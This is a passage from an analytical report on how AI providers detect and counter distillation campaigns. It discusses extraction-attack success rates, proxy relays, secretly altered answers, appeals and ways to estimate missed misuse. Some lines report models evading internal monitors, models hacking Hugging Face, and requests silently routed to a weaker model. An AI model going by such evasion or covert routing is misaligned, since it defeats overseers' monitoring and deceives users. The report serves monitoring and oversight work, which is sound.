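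A reduction in the same range would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges. Even the lower number is more than three times the size of Xiaomi's whole campaign. The reduction probably makes distillation much slower and more expensive, but a laboratory could still collect a useful dataset.

Anthropic reports a false positive rate of less than 0.1% for the classifier that blocks extraction attempts. This is not the share of blocked customers who are innocent. If the rate applies to requests, a rate just under 0.1% would mean almost 1,000 wrong blocks in every million harmless requests.

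Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, though this is the number of accounts, not operators. The company says it turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, which suggests that the measures blocked a substantial amount of use. The lost revenue also gives its sales staff a reason to resist stricter rules.

### OpenAI's results from November 2026

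OpenAI's figures, published on 20 November, come mainly from a test rather than from customer traffic. Automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses tried to recover reasoning the model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated safeguards.

IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* adds that the results combine six attacking models. It also reports a second test, which targeted reasoning from the current request, where the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. That is a reduction by a factor of about 25, compared with 270 in the first test, so an attacker would now do better with the second approach.

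Several changes contributed to the fall. OpenAI trained the newer model to refuse extraction requests, added classifiers for prompts and outputs, and restricted the reuse of reasoning across conversations, models and organisations. The test compares the old model and safeguards with the new ones, so it cannot show how much each change helped. It also does not measure how much data real distillers collect, so the 0.2% is not comparable with Anthropic's estimate.

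A low success rate matters less when an operator can make many attempts easily. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce about nine successes. The operator could then repeat whatever had worked, as the laboratory that tested 12,000 techniques on Claude did. The provider has to notice the failed attempts and block the successful techniques before the operator can use them at scale.

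OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week for unauthorised distillation. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the pace rose significantly over the summer. The figure counts enforcement actions, so it could rise because OpenAI detects more distillation, because more people are distilling its models, or because banned operators open new accounts more often.

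### Altering answers in secret

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the campaigns gain less. The best argument for this is that the operator may not notice. An operator who gets a refusal knows to try other words or another account, while one who gets a slightly worse answer may add it to the training data and waste computing time. The provider can also keep mapping the network because the account stays open. Zhipu gave up on Fable after the safeguards spoiled its results, which suggests that bad data can end a campaign, or at least move it to another model.

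The advisory reports that the companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, which is a good reason to doubt that subtle changes would work for long. A distiller can run code to see whether it works and compare a math answer with a known solution. Large changes would therefore be easy to find in the subjects distillers value most, and changes small enough to pass the checks would probably do less damage to the student model.

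A more serious objection to altering answers is that it can harm innocent people. Because harmful accounts are rare, even a detector that seldom flags innocent accounts can produce mostly false alerts. Altering answers in response to its alerts would deceive innocent customers, some of whom might use the answers in a medical study or a bridge design. They could not appeal, because they would not know their answers had been altered. Altered answers can also harm bystanders when the suspicion is correct. When Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, altered answers would have reached people who thought they were using Kimi.

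Anthropic tried a milder form of secrecy in June 2026. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a less capable model. The company had disclosed the practice in a 319-page safety document, but users could not tell when it affected them. Researchers objected, and the day after Fable 5's release Anthropic apologised and said it would make every such switch visible, though it kept the restriction.

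That case involved weaker answers rather than deliberately false ones, and it still damaged trust within a day. If customers knew that a provider sometimes falsified answers, they could suspect sabotage behind any ordinary mistake. Falsifying answers also carries legal risk. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes an Anthropic policy that allows the company to "block or modify model outputs" when a request breaks the rules. Customers can't tell from such a general clause which answers to distrust, and ConductAtlas warns that modifying outputs without telling users could raise questions under US law on deceptive practices.

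The case against changing the substance of answers is stronger than the case for it. A provider might justify changing them when people have reviewed evidence strong enough for a ban and the traffic consists of artificial tasks whose answers no customer will rely on. But with that much evidence, it could usually ban the accounts instead. Withholding reasoning or switching models openly reduces what a distiller gains without misleading anyone. A watermark also alters answers, by leaving a detectable pattern in their wording, but Anthropic discloses which of its models use one.

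### Making informative answers cost more work

Another option is to keep every answer correct but require more computation to obtain some of them. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Kaleem and colleagues (2022) proposed that a customer's computer solve a puzzle before it receives an answer. The computer has to find a number that, when combined with the request and put through a standard scrambling function, gives a result that starts with d zeros in binary. This takes 2^d attempts on average, while the provider can check the solution in one.

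In this scheme, the provider sets the puzzle's difficulty by estimating how much the answer reveals. It trains a group of models on separate parts of the training data and compares their answers. If nearly all agree, the answer depends little on any one part and the puzzle is easy, but the puzzle gets harder as they disagree more, because the answer then reveals more. At a million attempts per second, a puzzle with d = 20 takes about one second and one with d = 26 takes about 67 seconds.

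In tests on image classifiers, this increased attackers' work by up to 100 times and ordinary users' work by no more than about two times. An honest customer mistaken for an attacker loses some time and electricity, and the provider never has to accuse anyone.

The method would be hard to transfer to a large language model. Training a group of such models just to estimate leakage would be extremely expensive, and a distiller who asks ordinary questions would get puzzles no harder than other users get. The largest distillers also have plenty of computing power. If each of Alibaba's 1.6 million daily exchanges had required a 67-second puzzle, about 1,240 processor cores running around the clock could have solved them. That is a minor expense for a company with its own cloud business, but a student with an old laptop would notice every delay.

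### Notice and appeals

A useful notice to customers states what the provider restricted, which rule applied and how to challenge the decision. Anthropic's response to a blocked request gives a policy category and a short explanation. It also includes instructions to contact support with the request's identification number if rewording the request doesn't work. Platforms that label their end customers can check whether Anthropic has restricted one of them, and Anthropic is beta testing an automatic alert for these restrictions.

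An operator can also use the category, trying different wordings until it disappears. A provider can limit this by naming the rule without revealing the score, the threshold or the signals that linked the account to others. For a ban based on account linking, the notice could say that the account appeared to belong to a prohibited network. An innocent customer could then explain that it shares an office or payment card with others.

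Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* tells banned users to appeal by logging in with the banned account and filling out a form. The company's published totals show how often appeals succeed. The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). For 2025, the number of bans comes from Anthropic's previous update, and the appeal figures come from No AI Lockout, a campaign for better appeals that cites the same source.

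| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously, or both. Overturned bans were 0.4% of all bans in 2026, but the error rate is probably higher, because there were only about 3.5 appeals for every 100 bans and some innocent users probably gave up or never saw the form. The 10.6% success rate among appeals can't be applied to all bans, because many of the banned accounts with no appeal would have been fakes. The totals also cover every kind of violation, not only distillation.

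No AI Lockout says that ordinary users face "a form and silence", while a public post can sometimes get a platform's attention. A provider could partly address this by publishing how long appeals take and having someone other than the original reviewer decide them. It could also restore limited access during the review for businesses that depend on the service, unless the suspected harm is severe.

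### Sharing indicators with other companies

Operators that use several AI providers can keep working if one bans them, so companies share technical details that help others recognise the same activity. These indicators include network addresses, website domains and prompt patterns. In the dating-app case, Anthropic published some of the studio's domains, told Apple and Google who was behind the apps in their stores, and told other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

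The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its member companies have signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation. This distinction is important because a report about a licensed customer could lead other providers to cut off that customer's access.

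After its July 2026 case, OpenAI shared its findings with the Forum and through government channels. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI warned about systems that let customers carry reasoning from one request to another. Such weaknesses are probably the most useful findings to share, because another company can fix them without deciding whether any particular person is guilty. OpenAI also worked with outside providers to disrupt accounts whose traffic had moved through their services.

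Government agencies often mark shared reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share the information. The September advisory is labeled "clear", so anyone may distribute it. A stricter label would suit a list of addresses in current use, because operators who saw the list would know which addresses to abandon.

Several laws limit what companies may share. Under the GDPR, a company needs a lawful basis to share network addresses and account details that can identify a person. US law restricts when communications services may disclose the content of their customers' messages, though how it applies to AI services is unsettled. Under competition law, rivals that exchange facts and then make their own decisions take less legal risk than rivals that agree on whom to refuse.

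The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection, including from antitrust claims, when they share indicators of cyber threats. They must first remove personal information that they know is unrelated to the threat. The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025, so the protection depends on Congress continuing to renew it. The Act also excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms, which could matter for distillation.

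A provider that plans to refer a campaign to the authorities should preserve evidence of how the operator obtained the accounts as well as what they collected. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, thinks distillation as the laboratories describe it is very unlikely to support a trade-secret claim, and warns against treating every breach of terms as theft. It considers the use of false identities and other ways around access limits more serious legally, because they could support a civil or criminal claim of computer fraud.

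Some referrals are compulsory. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. About 84% came from automatic matches with known abuse images, which are much stronger evidence than an unusual pattern of use.

A company that receives an indicator from a competitor should check it against its own records before acting. An IP address that one provider links to a distiller may also serve hundreds of students who use the same proxy network. Each shared indicator should come with a date, a level of confidence and a contact for corrections. If the company that shared the indicator later overturns its ban, it can tell the others so that the customer does not have to appeal to each of them.

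## Judging whether the monitoring works

A provider can count the accounts it banned but not the harmful ones it missed. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. A later update from Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 for the next six months, and the total then rose to 1.45 million and 11.4 million in the following two periods. These totals alone do not explain why bans fell by more than a third and then rose so steeply.

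Ignoring mistaken bans, the number of bans is the number of harmful accounts multiplied by the share the provider detects. The latest rise in bans would fit a constant 14.5 million harmful accounts with detection improving from 10% to 79%, which would mean missed accounts fell from about 13 million to 3 million. It would fit equally well a constant detection rate, with both harmful accounts and missed accounts rising nearly eightfold.

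### Estimating what the monitors missed

Staff could review a random sample of the accounts that no detector flagged, but harmful accounts are too rare for this to work well. If 1,000 accounts in a million are harmful and the detectors catch 900 of them, reviewing 10,000 unflagged accounts would find about one of the remaining 100. Four other methods require less manual review.

A separate team can run test campaigns by opening accounts, imitating a real operator and recording whether the monitors detect the activity. If the monitors catch 16 of 20 campaigns, the estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few tests the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. Even if the monitors caught all 20, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

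The analysts shouldn't know which accounts belong to the test, because they might look harder than usual. A few managers do need to know, so that nobody reports the test team to the police or sends its details to other companies. The team also has to keep inventing methods. OpenAI retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and also ran new automated attacks. The old attacks show whether earlier repairs still hold, while the new ones are better evidence about attacks that nobody has reported yet. A test team can't use some methods, such as buying stolen keys, because they're illegal.

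A provider can also run a new detector on old logs. If the detector finds 40 confirmed campaigns in last month's records and the existing monitors had caught 30 of them, the monitors missed ten. This is a minimum, because the new detector will have missed some campaigns too. Retention rules limit how far back a provider can apply this method. Under its standard terms, Anthropic generally keeps only flagged text beyond 30 days, so a new detector run on year-old text could not find the cases that earlier detectors missed.

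Reports from other companies can help a provider see what its monitoring missed, because many operators use several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillers spread their work so that no single point of detection reveals it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning influence operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. Suppose a competitor reports 12 proxy networks, and a provider finds traces of eight in its own records but had acted against only five. It missed three of the eight, and the true share missed is probably higher, since the competitor could report only operators it had caught.

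### Capture-recapture with two detectors

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. A provider can do the same with two detectors. If detector A finds n₁ campaigns, detector B finds n₂, and m campaigns appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose detector A finds 60 campaigns, detector B finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. B found 24 of A's 60, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all campaigns, then its 40 represent a total of 100. Together the detectors found 60 + 40 − 24 = 76, so they missed an estimated 24.

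This works only if B is no more likely to find a campaign that A finds than any other campaign. In the next table, A always finds 60 of the 100 campaigns and B always finds 40, and only the overlap changes.

| Relation between the detectors | On both lists | Found by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated missed | Actually missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 24 | 76 | 100 | 24 | 24 |
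| Tend to find the same campaigns | 36 | 64 | 67 | 3 | 36 |
| Tend to find different campaigns | 12 | 88 | 200 | 112 | 12 |

The second row shows the dangerous case. Two detectors that both look for repeated prompt templates will often agree, and their agreement lowers the formula's estimate of how many campaigns remain undetected, so the team would report three missed campaigns when there were 36.

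Detectors with nothing in common can still be correlated, because some campaigns are easier to find by any method. For example, there might be 100 careless campaigns and 100 careful ones, with each detector finding 80% of the careless ones and 10% of the careful ones, independently within each group. The formula would then estimate about ten missed campaigns, when the real number is 85. Making separate estimates for large and small campaigns, or for different kinds of operator, reduces this error. So does pairing detectors that use different evidence, such as payment records and prompt text. The result is still best read as a minimum, particularly because it excludes campaigns that neither detector could ever find, such as the purchase of transcripts from a reseller.

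Mistakes in account linking have the opposite effect. If A finds half of an operator's accounts and B finds the other half, the team may record two campaigns with no overlap and overestimate the total.

### Measures for a whole campaign

The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of success against an operator who has thousands more. Four other measures better describe what happened in a campaign.

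| Measure | What to count | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | From the first harmful request to the alert that started the investigation | Starting the clock when traffic peaked |
| Exchanges obtained before disruption | Every useful answer delivered to all linked accounts | Counting only the requests that matched a rule |
| Time until return | From disruption to the same operator's next useful answer | Treating an unrecognised return as no return |
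| Innocent accounts affected per campaign stopped | Wrongly banned, restricted or interrupted accounts, divided by campaigns stopped | Counting only successful appeals |

The measured response time can depend heavily on the starting point. OpenAI's July case took 27 days from the first activity to full disruption, but only four from the first peak. Delays also occur when a company's own models are involved, even though it should be able to monitor those best. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn that its own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face until a week later, and then added more monitoring of its agents.

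Average detection times also leave out campaigns that nobody detects. If a provider finds six campaigns within a day and never finds four others, its average looks excellent. If a better detector later uncovers one of those four after six months, the average gets much worse even though the monitoring has improved. Planted campaigns avoid this problem because the team knows when each one began and can report the share caught within an hour, a day or a week.

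Innocent customers can lose work even if their accounts aren't banned. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the model's safeguards may mistakenly flag legitimate activity, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT, users may be able to review the flagged action, but a flagged API task stops. A count of overturned bans would not include these stopped tasks.

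### From days to data

Time to detection matters mainly because of what the operator collects in the meantime:

exchanges obtained = exchanges per day × (days to detection + days from detection to disruption).

Moonshot's ten-day relay carried about 30,000 requests a day. If a provider took three days to detect a campaign of that size and one more to ban the accounts, the operator would have 120,000 exchanges, or 240 million tokens assuming 2,000 tokens per answer. The campaign Google described used 100,000 prompts. To keep the operator below that number, the provider would have to detect the campaign and ban the accounts within three days and eight hours.

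At the average rate of Alibaba's campaign, about 1.6 million exchanges a day, the operator would pass 100,000 exchanges in 90 minutes. A ban within two hours, which Anthropic sometimes achieves, would come too late to keep the total below that number. A provider therefore needs a target for how many exchanges an operator can complete before being banned, as well as a target for how quickly the ban happens.

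The total also has to include an operator's returns. If the slower operator comes back twice in the same month and the provider takes four days each time, the total is 360,000. Reporting this as three separate cases of 120,000 would make the result look better than it was.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

These measures describe past campaigns, but a company releasing a model has to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for future ones. It can set out its reasoning in a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The simplest safety case is that the model cannot do the harmful thing. If it can, the developer has to argue that its safeguards keep the risk low.

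*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. It concerns novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) who spend over two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts write harmful requests that such a person would need answered. A red team, paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the answers. The developer records how much time each member spends and how many requests succeed.

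Bans would constantly interrupt this test, so the developer measures their effect separately. When a red-team member would have lost an account in the main test, the developer tells them and adds time to their score instead of banning them. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust that estimate to account for illegal methods the team can't use.

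The results feed a model of yearly risk,

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) describes how long people persist, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. Safeguards lower the risk by stretching p(t). If someone makes Q requests a day and needs time E(r) to evade the safeguards for r requests, progress that used to take r/Q days now takes r/Q + E(r).

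In an invented example, a project needs 60 answers and gets two a day from an unprotected assistant, so it takes 30 days. Finding ways past the refusals and classifiers adds 25 days. Four bans, each causing a five-day delay, add another 20. There are ten attempts a year, and anyone who finishes has a 5% chance of success.

| Situation | Days needed | Attempts that last that long | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
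|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No assistant | 90 | 8% | 0.04 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Safeguards without bans | 55 | 18% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Safeguards with bans | 75 | 10% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The developer multiplies the uplift by D to get the added damage, then compares the result with a threshold chosen in advance. It keeps testing after release and promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the forecast risk approaches that threshold. In the paper's illustrative simulation, a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard would take three months to push the risk past the threshold, so a one-month response would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary.

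### Testing the assumptions

The model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. This is plausible for a novice working alone on a weapon, but much less plausible for the operators that monitoring teams encounter most often.

In the model, a fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly and independent of one another. But someone who sells a jailbreak can help hundreds of buyers on the same day, and publicity may attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Each attempt in the model also takes at least two weeks, whereas a single intrusion in the espionage campaign of September 2025 could take only hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

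Another assumption is that people make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. That was not true of the research platform that sent blocked biology prompts to more permissive models, and a test confined to one company's assistant would miss what people gain by combining several. A further assumption is that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time people need, but it might let a novice do something that no amount of time would have made possible.

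The last assumption is that requests beyond a fixed daily number bring no real benefit, but nearly every extra answer is useful to a distiller. A safety case for distillation would therefore need to use a different outcome, such as the cost of collecting a dataset large enough to improve a rival model.

The delay from bans deserves the closest check. The hypothetical developer uses government-backed identity checks, so a banned novice struggles to open another account, but customers of a real proxy network may not notice a ban. If each ban in the example delayed the novice by an hour instead of five days, the uplift would rise from 0.01 to about 0.05, the same as without bans. A developer could miss this if its red team tried only to open accounts, not to rent access to someone else's.

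Choosing pessimistic numbers everywhere is only a partial solution because, as Clymer and colleagues recognise, the resulting evaluations may repeatedly raise false alarms about disaster and burden companies needlessly. The estimate is most useful when its conclusion holds even if the doubtful inputs change a lot.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks for less mathematics and covers more kinds of safeguard. The UK government body recommends five steps:

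1. State what the safeguards must prevent, against whom and under which assumptions.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others effective.
3. Gather evidence, with outside parties either producing it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessment.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

The institute presents the safety case in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* as a continuation of this work, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper, so the two are not independent endorsements of one method. They do complement each other. The principles let a company decide what counts as sufficient, which a company keen to release a model could abuse, while the safety case requires it to name a number. But that number depends on expert guesses about how many people will try and how long they will persist, and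 the principles protect better against convenient guesses because they require outside criticism.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders currently see several kinds of disclosure, none of which includes an estimate of missed misuse.

| Disclosure in 2026 | What readers learn | What they cannot work out |
|---|---|---|
| System cards and safety summaries | How the model and its safeguards did in tests | How much real misuse gets through |
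| Threat reports | Dates, methods and size of selected cases | How typical those cases are |
| Enforcement totals | Bans, appeals and overturned bans | How many harmful accounts remain |
| Reports required by EU law | Moderation, enforcement and complaints on parts of a consumer service | How well the company monitors its API |

The last row refers to the EU's Digital Services Act. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) uses the regulator's standard templates, which should make it easier to compare companies. It describes automated detection and user reports, but covers only certain features of Claude.ai.

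Even lawmakers depend on the companies' own classifications. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee in April about 16 million interactions that Anthropic "judged to be distillation attempts", and an outsider could hardly claim more than that. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that Anthropic's later estimate of how far it had cut extraction also rests on internal evaluations. The company does not know how long its new defences will last. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic has not yet observed a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against them, which may mean that nobody has made one or that one succeeded unnoticed.

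Outsiders can check whether some flaws have been fixed. The researchers who got weaker models to write out stronger models' encrypted reasoning reported the flaw to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Tom's Hardware writes that the same attacks no longer worked after the companies acknowledged the report. This confirms a fix, but not that the companies were monitoring for such attacks. A provider could let outsiders test its monitoring by authorising researchers to run simulated extraction or misuse campaigns and telling them afterwards which accounts it had flagged.

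The price of resold access is another possible clue. If bans became more effective, resellers would have to replace accounts more often and would probably charge more. Prices also depend on demand and on how generous subscription plans are, so they are weak evidence unless researchers track them for some time.

Providers keep their detection methods secret because operators would adapt to them. A critic can accept this and still argue that a company could publish how often its rules fail without publishing the rules themselves. The AI Security Institute similarly recommends that companies show their full justification to relevant outside parties and consider publishing a redacted version.

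Publishing exact, current detection figures could do some harm. An operator who learned that detection usually takes four days might change accounts every three. Broad ranges published six months late would be of little use to him. OpenAI has already disclosed a comparable weakness by reporting that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to. The need for secrecy therefore justifies withholding thresholds and the attributes used to link accounts, but it is a poor reason to withhold every estimate of the miss rate.

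### Questions for an assessor

| Question | What a sufficient answer contains |
|---|---|
| How much harmful use do you miss? | A range from at least two methods, with the reasons they might be wrong together |
| Who runs the planted campaigns? | A team outside monitoring; the number run and caught, by type; analysts who did not know |
| How quickly do you detect a campaign? | The share of planted campaigns caught within an hour, a day and a week |
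| How much do operators obtain? | Useful answers delivered to all linked accounts, including after each return |
| What does a ban cost an operator? | A recent test of the time and money needed to regain access, including through resellers |
| How many innocent customers do you affect? | Wrong bans, restrictions and stopped tasks, estimated from a random sample and not only from appeals |
| What would make you restrict the model? | A threshold and deadline set in advance, and a named person with the authority to act |
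| Who has checked these answers? | An independent examiner with access to the records, and a published summary that includes unfavourable findings |
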